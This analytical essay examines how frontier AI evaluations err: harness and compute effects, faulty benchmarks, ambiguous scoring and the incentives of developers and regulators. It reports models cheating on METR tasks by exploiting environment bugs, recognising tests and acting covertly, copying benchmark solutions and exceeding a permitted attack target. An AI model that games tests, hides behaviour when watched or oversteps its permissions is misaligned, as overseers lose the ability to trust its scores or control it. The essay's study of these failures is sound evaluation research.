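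A change of harness can easily look like progress in the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a capability claim describes only a testing configuration unless it also explains how testers drew the capability out.

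Evaluation results also depend on how much computing power a model can use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger computing budgets than testers usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gains in percentage points, except for the larger-budget gain on HealthBench, which is in the benchmark's own points.

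| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
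| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a model as successful if any of its submissions was correct. That is reasonable for an attacker who can check whether an exploit works, but it overstates how well the model serves someone who has to trust a single answer. When they scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

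The effect is clearest in cybersecurity. In a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that the best current models complete tasks about two hours long 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long at the same rate with 50 million. A developer with a trigger set at eight hours would have cleared such a model with the smaller budget and flagged it with the larger one.

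Evaluations with small budgets miss the most dangerous abilities first, because the computing power a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so an evaluation with a fixed budget will understate capability by more each year. AISI found that the recent trend in cyber capability was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

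Correcting this error may be cheap. A summary of AISI's work with Irregular, *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, puts the cost of a run at 50 million tokens at about $10 on average and $60 at most. At $10 a run, a developer could attempt all 71 challenges five times for about $3,600.

Testers can also underestimate a model because it refuses to help them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards on. Meta described some models in its cybersecurity tests as having no guardrails, but these models still refused some requests. Bowen and colleagues want companies to test each model without safeguards, to show how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, and again with them, to show whether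 they work.

### Can an evaluation set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but never an upper one. When a model fails a task, testers have no principled way of knowing whether they got the best out of it, and the same model might succeed with better tools or further training. More thorough testing of the same kind doesn't solve this problem.

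The main example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. The model exploited 5% of them in the original test. With tools from a project called Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when given several attempts.

Kaur's analysis partly supports them. If the question is whether any procedure could make a model produce a dangerous output, a clean result is almost as likely from a model that can produce one as from a model that can't. A clean result is therefore very weak evidence, but a single reproduced failure can be nearly conclusive.

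But a developer with a safety threshold only needs the probability that a dangerous ability is present to be below *t*, not proof that the ability is absent. In the running example, a long clean record lowers that probability from 5% to 0.26% even with a 5% blind spot. Barnett and Thiergart would probably reply that nobody knows the blind spot is as small as 5%. Their argument is therefore a better reason to worry about *h* than to ignore clean results.

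Barnett and Thiergart also concede that evaluations could, in principle, assess the risk of misuse, because testers have to find only what a human attacker could find. Testers may have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model, and a hostile state may be better at elicitation than the testers. They thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time would miss important threats or fail to bring out dangerous abilities.

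If a model's score stops rising as the budget increases, as HealthBench scores did within the usual budget for all six models, it may have reached an upper limit only for that testing method. As ARC Prize raised Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum in the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% to 54.8%, 59.3% and then 62.7%. A tester who saw only those results might have guessed that Astra's limit was not far above 63%, but a different harness brought its score to nearly 100%.

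### Ambiguous scoring

The result of a finished test can still depend on how testers score the model's behavior. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or breaking the rules of the task. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

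| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

If the trigger were 40 hours, the model would fall below it by METR's standard method and above it by either alternative. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could also have done the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a way round the rules may be a dangerous ability in itself. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

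METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. From these it concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. More runs might have narrowed each interval, but METR would still have had to choose between the treatments.

Definitions can matter just as much for tests of behaviour. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition of deception for one environment, an impossible coding task. The change cut the measured rate of covert actions from 57% to 2.1%, so the model looked much safer although its behaviour hadn't changed. The stricter definition may well be better, but a developer should choose its definition before seeing the results. With a limit of 10%, for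 example, the model would fail under the first definition and pass under the second.

### Faulty tasks

Many benchmarks contain tasks that no model can pass honestly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark in which models repair real software. The audit covered the 138 of 500 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Most commonly, a task's tests rejected correct solutions over details that the instructions didn't mention.

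That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If models could never pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the leading score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also found an error that raises scores. Every frontier model it examined could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions, which the models must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case by using its knowledge of the software's later release notes.

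OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human judgement found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while engineers reviewing the same suspicious tasks found 249 (34.1%). Some tests were too strict and made models look weaker, while others checked too little and made models look stronger by accepting incomplete solutions. The engineers named insufficient checking as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

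The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark, so even if they passed every sound task, they must also have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the benchmark, by the engineers' count. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The broken tasks may also explain part of the small gain that McFadyen and colleagues saw from larger budgets on SWE-Bench Pro, since more computing power doesn't help with an impossible task.

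FrontierMath had even more errors. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, released a corrected version in June 2026. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

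The models kept their ranking because the errors affected them all in much the same way. But a developer with a safety threshold needs to know whether a model's score is above a fixed level, and a benchmark that is good enough for choosing the best model can still make a dangerous one appear safe.

Audits are affordable by the standards of the running example. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that an automated filter had flagged, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Assuming each review took an hour and cost $100, the audit would have cost $143,000. But an audit can miss errors if it examines only the tasks that a filter flags or that models fail. A developer worried about overstated scores should also check a sample of the tasks its model passed.

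### Models that recognise tests

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions, in which a model secretly works against its instructions. It reports that during one training run aimed only at improving capabilities, the rate at which the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

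In the main experiment, researchers trained o3 and o4-mini not to act covertly. OpenAI reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Meanwhile, the share of cases in which the models wrote about being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. To find out whether this affected the results, the researchers added or removed remarks about a possible test in the models' reasoning. These edits changed how often the models acted covertly, so recognising tests was a cause of the results.

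The researchers think that greater awareness of tests probably explains part of the improvement. For o3, written awareness rose by about two percentage points while covert actions fell by nearly 13, so written awareness can account for only a small part of the fall. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, and these figures don't measure how often that happens.

More recent rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. Forkast reports that Apollo found written awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may just mention them less often.

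METR said it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer problems, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It found it fairly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught the misbehaviour, because the same monitoring would probably catch worse behaviour.

### Tests that differ from real use

Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations, using one measure of similarity in wording and one of similarity in meaning. On both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries (about 0.18 compared with 0.06). The two benchmarks were about as different from each other as from the real queries, so passing both doesn't show that a model is safe across the range of requests between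 them.

This doesn't show that the benchmarks make models look safer or more dangerous, because the real queries came from ordinary users. Kaur points out that an attack benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble what attackers do. To check, researchers would need a large collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of no public one and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

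Capability tests can also err in either direction. Barnett and Thiergart note that a real setting may allow approaches that a narrow test rules out, so a model could do more harm than its score suggests. A model may also do well on written questions about laboratory work but be of little use to a novice who lacks practical skills. The most direct check is a randomised uplift study of novices doing real laboratory tasks. But it measures the help from only the models tested, and better ones may appear before the study ends.

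### Why these figures are not blind-spot probabilities

None of these measurements can replace the invented 5% in the running example. An error counts towards *h* only if extra trials can't overcome it. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, evaluators can still detect a dangerous model with the other 70%. The broken tasks lower the detection rate *p*, but more trials can make up for that.

AISI comes closer to measuring systematic error with its finding that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens. An evaluation with smaller token budgets would miss those successes. But 8% is a share of tasks, and evaluators would probably notice a model that can solve the hardest ones from its results on the others.

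The rates at which models recognise tests are also not values of *h*. A model that hides its behaviour in a random 16% of samples can still reveal it in the rest. But if a model always recognises the one kind of test that would expose its behaviour, the method cannot detect that behaviour, even if the model recognises few tests overall.

An error in a score causes a blind spot only if the threshold lies between the measured score and the true one. A developer that set its trigger at 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have missed Astra no matter how many times it ran the Standard harness. With a trigger at 50%, the same harness would have caught Astra at the higher levels of reasoning effort. A large enough safety margin would therefore remove this kind of blind spot.

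### What a real estimate would take

Researchers can't estimate *h* from a single positive control. They would need many models known to be dangerous, mixed with some known to be safe. Testers who don't know which is which would run their usual evaluation on each model, with enough trials to make a chance miss unlikely. The share of dangerous models that still pass is an estimate of *h*, and the share of safe models that the testers flag gives the false-alarm rate.

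In a small published comparison of this kind, OpenAI tested whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra's result is more convincing because the test detected this behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol, but one detection is weak evidence of how often the test would miss it.

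Testers would have to catch 59 dangerous models out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that *h* is below 5%, using the exact version of the rule of three. They would have to catch 157 out of 157 to show that *h* is below 1.9%, the level the developer in the running example needs for a 0.1% threshold.

Whether this is worth paying for depends on the price of a trial. If *p* is 0.1%, the testers need about 3,000 trials per model, or 177,000 for 59 dangerous models. At $1,000 a trial, this would cost $177 million, more than the developer could gain from the release. At $10 a trial, about the average for AISI's long cyber runs, it would cost $1.8 million.

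The value depends on the threshold. Suppose the developer's best guess for *h* is 5%, and it holds that guess about as firmly as if it had already seen a method miss one dangerous model out of 20. After the method catches *n* more models and misses none, the guess becomes

1/(20 + *n*).

With 59 models, that is about 1.3%. The chance of such a perfect result is about 24%. A developer facing a harm of $100 billion would otherwise hold its model back, but after a perfect result it could test and release the model for an expected gain of about $32 million. At $10 a trial, the study is therefore worth about $7.7 million before its cost, well above $1.8 million.

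If the harm is $10 billion, the developer would test and release the model at a 5% blind spot anyway. It would change its mind only if the method missed about a quarter of the dangerous models, which is unlikely, so the study is worth less than $0.4 million as information. The study could still be worth buying if the misses showed the developer how to repair its method, because lowering *h* by one percentage point is worth about $5 million at this harm. Several developers could also share the cost, or one could use the result for several releases.

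These values assume that the dangerous models differ enough for each to be an independent test of the evaluation. Fifty-nine versions of one model might provide only as much evidence as a few independent models. Researchers would also have to train many of the models to be dangerous, and a deliberately trained ability may be easier to detect than one that emerged in ordinary training. If so, the study would underestimate *h*.

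A developer can get cheaper evidence from its own past evaluations. Each time it retests an old model with better tools or a larger budget, it can record whether the original evaluation had put the model on the wrong side of a threshold. It would have to record every comparison, including those where the result didn't change. Published examples such as GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 100% attract attention because the gap is so large, so they can't show how often such gaps occur.

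## Would a developer bound by an outside threshold spend the right amount?

The spending formulas are for a developer that counts the whole harm *C* as its own loss. But a developer may need only permission to deploy, because a regulator has set the threshold or because other people would suffer most of the harm. Such a developer tests less than it should according to the formulas, and the rule for passing affects how accurate it wants its tests to be.

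### Testing just enough to comply

In the running example with a harm of $10 billion, a detection rate of 0.1% and a price of $1,000 per trial, about 1,661 clean trials lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 5% to the threshold of about 1%. A developer that weighs the full harm should run about 6,215 trials.

After 1,661 trials, an unsafe model still has a 19% chance of a clean record, which leaves $95 million of expected harm. The expected benefit of releasing a safe model is also $95 million, because the threshold is the break-even point. If the developer stops there, the harm cancels the benefit and society loses the $1.7 million spent on testing. The other 4,554 trials would cost $4.6 million and prevent $94 million of expected harm.

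The developer has little reason to run more trials than the threshold requires. Suppose it earns $100 million from any release, safe or not, and other people bear the harm. Once it has reached the threshold, one more trial costs $1,000 and has about a one-in-100,000 chance of exposing a problem and stopping the release. That chance reduces the developer's expected earnings by another $990. The same trial prevents about $99,000 of expected harm to everyone else.

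The number of missing trials is

(1/*p*) ln[(1 − *q*)*Bp*/*c*],

as long as the threshold is no looser than the prior. The harm *C* has dropped out, so when a greater harm tightens the threshold, both kinds of developer add the same number of trials.

| Harm *C* | Threshold *t* | Trials needed to comply | Best number at full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.9 billion | 5% | 0 | 4,554 |
| $10 billion | 1% | 1,661 | 6,215 |
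| $100 billion | 0.1% | 3,963 | 8,517 |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | 6,266 | 10,820 |

A developer bound by an outside threshold can thus raise its spending by the right amount as the threshold gets stricter and still spend too little, because it started too low. The shortfall matters most for moderately strict thresholds, which a developer can meet with little or no testing.

A regulator could close the gap by setting a stricter limit. With a harm of $10 billion, lowering the limit from 1% to about 0.01% would make the developer run 6,215 trials. But if the detection rate were 0.01%, the same limit would require $62 million of testing when $39 million is best, and the extra $23 million would prevent only $9 million of harm. To choose the limit well, the regulator would have to know how good the test is and what it costs.

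Liability needs less information. A developer that expects to pay for 10% of any harm would lose $900 million by releasing an unsafe model, net of the $100 million it earns. It would therefore run about 3,807 trials, which gives society an expected gain of $80 million out of a possible $88 million. Even a share just above 2% would make it test beyond the threshold. A small share has a large effect because the best number of trials depends on the logarithm of the harm. Liability works only if the developer can pay, though, and 10% of a trillion-dollar harm could bankrupt it.

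Fines for breaking a rule have a different effect. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of such a fine gives a developer a strong reason to do the testing the rules require, but little reason to do more.

### The rule for passing

A regulator also has to decide what counts as being under a limit. Suppose the limit is a 1% rate of harm and the test's errors follow a normal distribution. The regulator could pass any model whose estimated rate is below 1%, or only models whose one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is below 1%. The next table shows how often models pass under each rule. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many trials.

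| Rule | True rate | Passes, standard error 0.5 points | Passes, standard error 0.25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate below 1% | 0.5% | 84% | 98% |
| Estimate below 1% | 1.2% | 34% | 21% |
| Estimate below 1% | 2% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Upper bound below 1% | 0.5% | 26% | 64% |
| Upper bound below 1% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Upper bound below 1% | 2% | 0.01% | Almost never |

Under the estimate rule, a developer with an unsafe model benefits from a noisier test. A developer that suspects its model's rate is 1.2% has a better chance of passing with the smaller test, which is also cheaper. If the release is worth $100 million, the extra noise is worth about $13 million to the developer.

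The upper-bound rule makes precision valuable to a developer with a safe model. At a true rate of 0.5%, quadrupling the number of trials raises the chance of passing by 38 percentage points, worth about $38 million. A noisy test still improves the odds for a model slightly over the limit, but no model at or over the limit has more than a 5% chance of passing. However, a small developer with a safe model may not be able to afford enough trials to prove that it is safe.

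OpenAI's automated tests use preset scores, which resemble the estimate rule unless OpenAI sets the scores low enough to allow for error. The safety margin in the EU's code of practice is closer to the upper-bound rule if the margin is larger for noisier tests. A fixed margin would move the limit without rewarding a developer for measuring more precisely.

### Why models that pass are riskier than they look

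Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high. The wiki page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their illustration, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

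A pass mark selects for favourable errors in the same way. With a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, models that pass the estimate rule have an average estimate of 0.36% if their true rate is 0.5%, and 0.81% if their true rate is 2%. A regulator that saw only the passing results would underestimate the risk in both groups, and by far more in the dangerous one.

Repeated attempts make this worse. A model with a true rate of 2% has a 2.3% chance of passing a single test, but a 21% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests and about a 50% chance of passing at least one of 30. If the developer instead pooled the results of ten tests, the standard error would fall to 0.16 points and the model would almost never pass. Under the upper-bound rule, a model exactly at the limit still has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

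Without intending to cheat, a developer may try several graders, revise its definition of a harmful answer or test several versions of a safeguard, then report the best result. In their 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler replaced some simulated figures but kept the finding that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. The problem is therefore likely to be worst when a developer chooses between nearly identical versions.

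Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards what one expected beforehand. The running example does this by combining the test result with the prior, but the calculation has to include the failed attempts. Outside evaluators who work inside a company, like Apollo's team at OpenAI, could help by recording every attempt, if their access covers the tests the company decides not to report.

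New data don't always remove the bias either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied methods that use a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under different decisions. They simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could produce higher expected employment than random assignment. The usual methods still reported gains of around 60%. Using one part of the data to choose a policy and another to evaluate it can't correct for bias in the predictive models.

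Something similar could happen if a developer used an automated grader to choose between safeguards. The chosen safeguard might make harmful answers less common, or only make them harder for that grader to recognise. Testing it on new prompts with the same grader wouldn't show which had happened.

### Lessons from drug approval

Drug regulation has the same division of roles, since a company usually pays for the trials and a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how a larger reward for approval can lead companies to test drugs they know are ineffective. A trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial.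 If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, the same test would produce a pool of approved drugs of which 56% are ineffective.

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, shows that to keep such companies out, the chance of approving a bad product should equal the cost of the trial divided by the company's benefit from approval. For an average late-stage drug trial, this is around 15%, much looser than the usual standards. Bates and colleagues are more worried because they consider cheap trials of very profitable drugs. At a trial cost of $50 million, requiring two successful trials deters a company whose placebo would earn $10 billion, but not one whose placebo would earn $100 billion.

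This kind of deterrence is weak for AI because an evaluation is often cheap compared with the value of a release. Suppose the developer in the running example privately knows that its model is unsafe. If it has to show 1,661 clean trials and can stop after a failure, it expects to pay about $0.8 million for a 19% chance of earning $100 million. The regulator would have to require about 4,600 trials to make the attempt unprofitable. Cheaper trials help an honest developer but also lower the cost of bluffing, so if a trial cost $100, the regulator would have to require about 6,900.

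Bates and colleagues propose letting the company earn more as its evidence improves. They measure evidence with an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is bad. If the regulator caps the company's earnings at the cost of the trial times the e-value, a company with a bad product can't expect a profit. They prove that when a regulator doesn't know how common bad products are, only a scheme with this property gives it the best worst-case result.

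In the running example, the e-value after *n* clean trials is 1/(1 − *p*)ⁿ, and it drops to zero after a failure. It is about 5 after 1,661 clean trials and about 500 after 6,215. A developer that paid in advance for 1,661 trials could therefore earn at most about $9 million. With 6,215 trials, the cap would be about $3 billion, too high to affect a $100 million release.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the idea to evidence that arrives in stages, with the company free to stop at any time. One of its schemes pays out at milestones. For example, a company that pays $10 million to enter could be allowed to earn $100 million when its e-value first reaches 20, and another $500 million when it reaches 100. A bad product has at most a one-in-20 chance of reaching the first milestone and a one-in-100 chance of reaching the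 second, so its expected earnings are no more than the entry cost.

An AI regulator could use a scheme like this for staged releases, but only for harms that grow with use, such as fraud. It would offer little protection against a small group that needs only one conversation to complete a biological weapon, or against a thief who copies the model before the first milestone. The scheme also assumes that the test can catch a bad product. If an evaluation has a 5% blind spot, the developer's e-value will be too high after a long clean record, and so will the cap.

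Bates and colleagues also assume that companies know whether their products work, though they acknowledge that companies seldom do. They leave out lawsuits and reputational damage, which discourage bluffing. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model companies that have private beliefs rather than certainty. They show how a regulator can choose an approval threshold while allowing for its effect on who applies, and check their model against drug-approval data. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) finds that a regulator can't guarantee a lower share of bad approvals without further assumptions about applicants' beliefs and behaviour. For AI, this means we can learn little from a good test alone about how many released models are unsafe.

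### Who decides when to stop testing?

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies how the division of authority affects the amount of research. In its model, a company pays for research as it goes, everyone sees the results, and the company benefits from approval whether or not the product is good. If the company can make one take-it-or-leave-it request for approval, it continues research only until the regulator is just willing to accept, as the developer with 1,661 trials does.

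If the regulator can keep asking for more evidence, it demands more than that, partly because it doesn't pay for the research. The company may then decide after bad early results that approval isn't worth pursuing. Henry and Ottaviani show that a regulator that can commit to a standard in advance should choose a somewhat more lenient one. The company then does more research before giving up, and both sides are better off.

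The best arrangement for society depends on the cost of research. When research is free and delay doesn't matter, a regulator that commits to a standard gets the ideal result, while a company that controls the process gets too many harmful products approved. When research is expensive enough, giving the company authority can be better, because companies otherwise abandon too many good products. In the running example, the best programme costs $6.2 million and protects a $95 million benefit, which favours a regulator that sets the standard. The argument for leaving the decision to developers is stronger for long agent tasks and large human studies. However, Henry and Ottaviani didn't study harms as extreme as those AI developers worry about.

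Drug research also shows how standards should vary with the stakes. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) compared the usual 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug with the chance that would minimise expected harm to patients. That chance was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

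In an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) also calculated the best trial sizes. The loosest standard was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, with 1,027 patients in each half of the trial. The strictest was 1.1% for chronic kidney disease, with 2,447 patients in each half. The standard is about 25 times stricter, but the trial is only 2.4 times as large. Even some of that increase is due to the number of patients with each disease, since a trial should be larger when its result will affect more people.

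These trials are smaller for the deadliest diseases because every extra patient delays the drug for everyone who needs it. The running example doesn't count the harm from delay, so the benefit *B* doesn't affect its best number of trials. If a model would do a lot of good, society loses more from each week of testing, and the developer should run fewer trials than the formula suggests.

Bates and colleagues object that the analysis by Isakov and colleagues leaves out companies' incentives, and that a much looser standard would encourage them to test unpromising drugs. Similarly, an AI regulator that relaxed its standard for highly beneficial models would attract developers that exaggerate the benefits.

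### Competitors as an excuse

A developer's threshold may also depend on what its competitors do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of 13 published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk compared with competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to conclude that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

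The argument for such clauses is that one developer's restraint achieves little if another's model already poses the same danger. Suppose a rival's unsafe model means that 90% of the $10 billion harm would happen anyway. Our developer's release would then add only $1 billion, which raises its threshold from 1% to about 9%. Its 5% prior is now below the threshold, so it can comply without testing.

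But the rival's model probably provides most of the benefits too. If releasing a second model adds only $10 million of benefit to society, the threshold is back at 1%. A developer that subtracts the harm its rival would cause anyway should also subtract the benefits its rival would provide. The developer's revenue is a poor measure of the benefit it adds, because much of that revenue may come from customers who would otherwise have used the rival's model.

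Williams and colleagues also doubt that developers can judge each other's models well enough. A developer may rely on a competitor's exaggerated claims or not know about the competitor's secret safeguards. It may also wrongly assume that the total risk stays the same, since some harms increase with the number of users and people can combine models. If each developer accepts a small increase in risk because of the others, the increases can add up. These clauses give a developer a reason to spend evaluation money on showing that its competitor's model is dangerous instead of on evaluating its own.

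Anthropic's 2026 policy, which came after that review, instead makes its stricter measures recommendations for the whole industry. This is more open about the effect of competition, but recommendations bind nobody, so they don't create a demand for testing. A rule that applied to every developer would do more, because a company that spent longer on testing would no longer lose customers to one that didn't.

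### Who should pay?

The best argument for making developers pay for evaluations is that they profit from the release. Paying also gives a company something to lose if it submits a model it believes to be unsafe. Developers already have the staff, computing power and access needed for testing. But developer funding becomes a problem when the developer also chooses the evaluator, the method and when to stop testing, as in the early AI audits that Ziosi and colleagues criticised.

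Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, adds that evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Many prominent evaluation groups receive money from the same sources as the policy organisations that campaign for more evaluation. They also get more attention for dramatic findings than for precise ones. A headline saying that a model schemes against its users draws almost as much attention if the rate is 1% as if it is 50%, so an evaluator gains little from measuring the rate well, though a threshold decision may depend on it. Leicht suggests that evaluators should work as ordinary companies, hired by governments or other bodies with no stake in the evaluation industry.

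Public funding makes sense because much of a test's value goes to people other than the developer. In the running example, the public would gain by paying $4.6 million for the 4,554 trials that a merely compliant developer leaves out. A regulator that pays for extra trials also has less reason to demand too many. But funding alone wouldn't be enough, because those trials have about a 1% chance of stopping the release, which gives the developer a reason to refuse them even if they are free.

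Full public funding would also remove the cost that discourages bluffing. Chugg and colleagues describe a model by Artola Velasco and others in which the regulator pays only part of the cost of an experiment. Alternatively, developers could pay a compulsory fee to a public body, which would choose the evaluators and the number of trials. In the running example, a non-refundable fee of about $18 million on top of the cost of testing would make bluffing unprofitable even with only 1,661 trials. A developer with a safe model worth $100 million could afford that, but one with a safe model worth $15 million couldn't, so the fee would have to depend on the expected value of the release.
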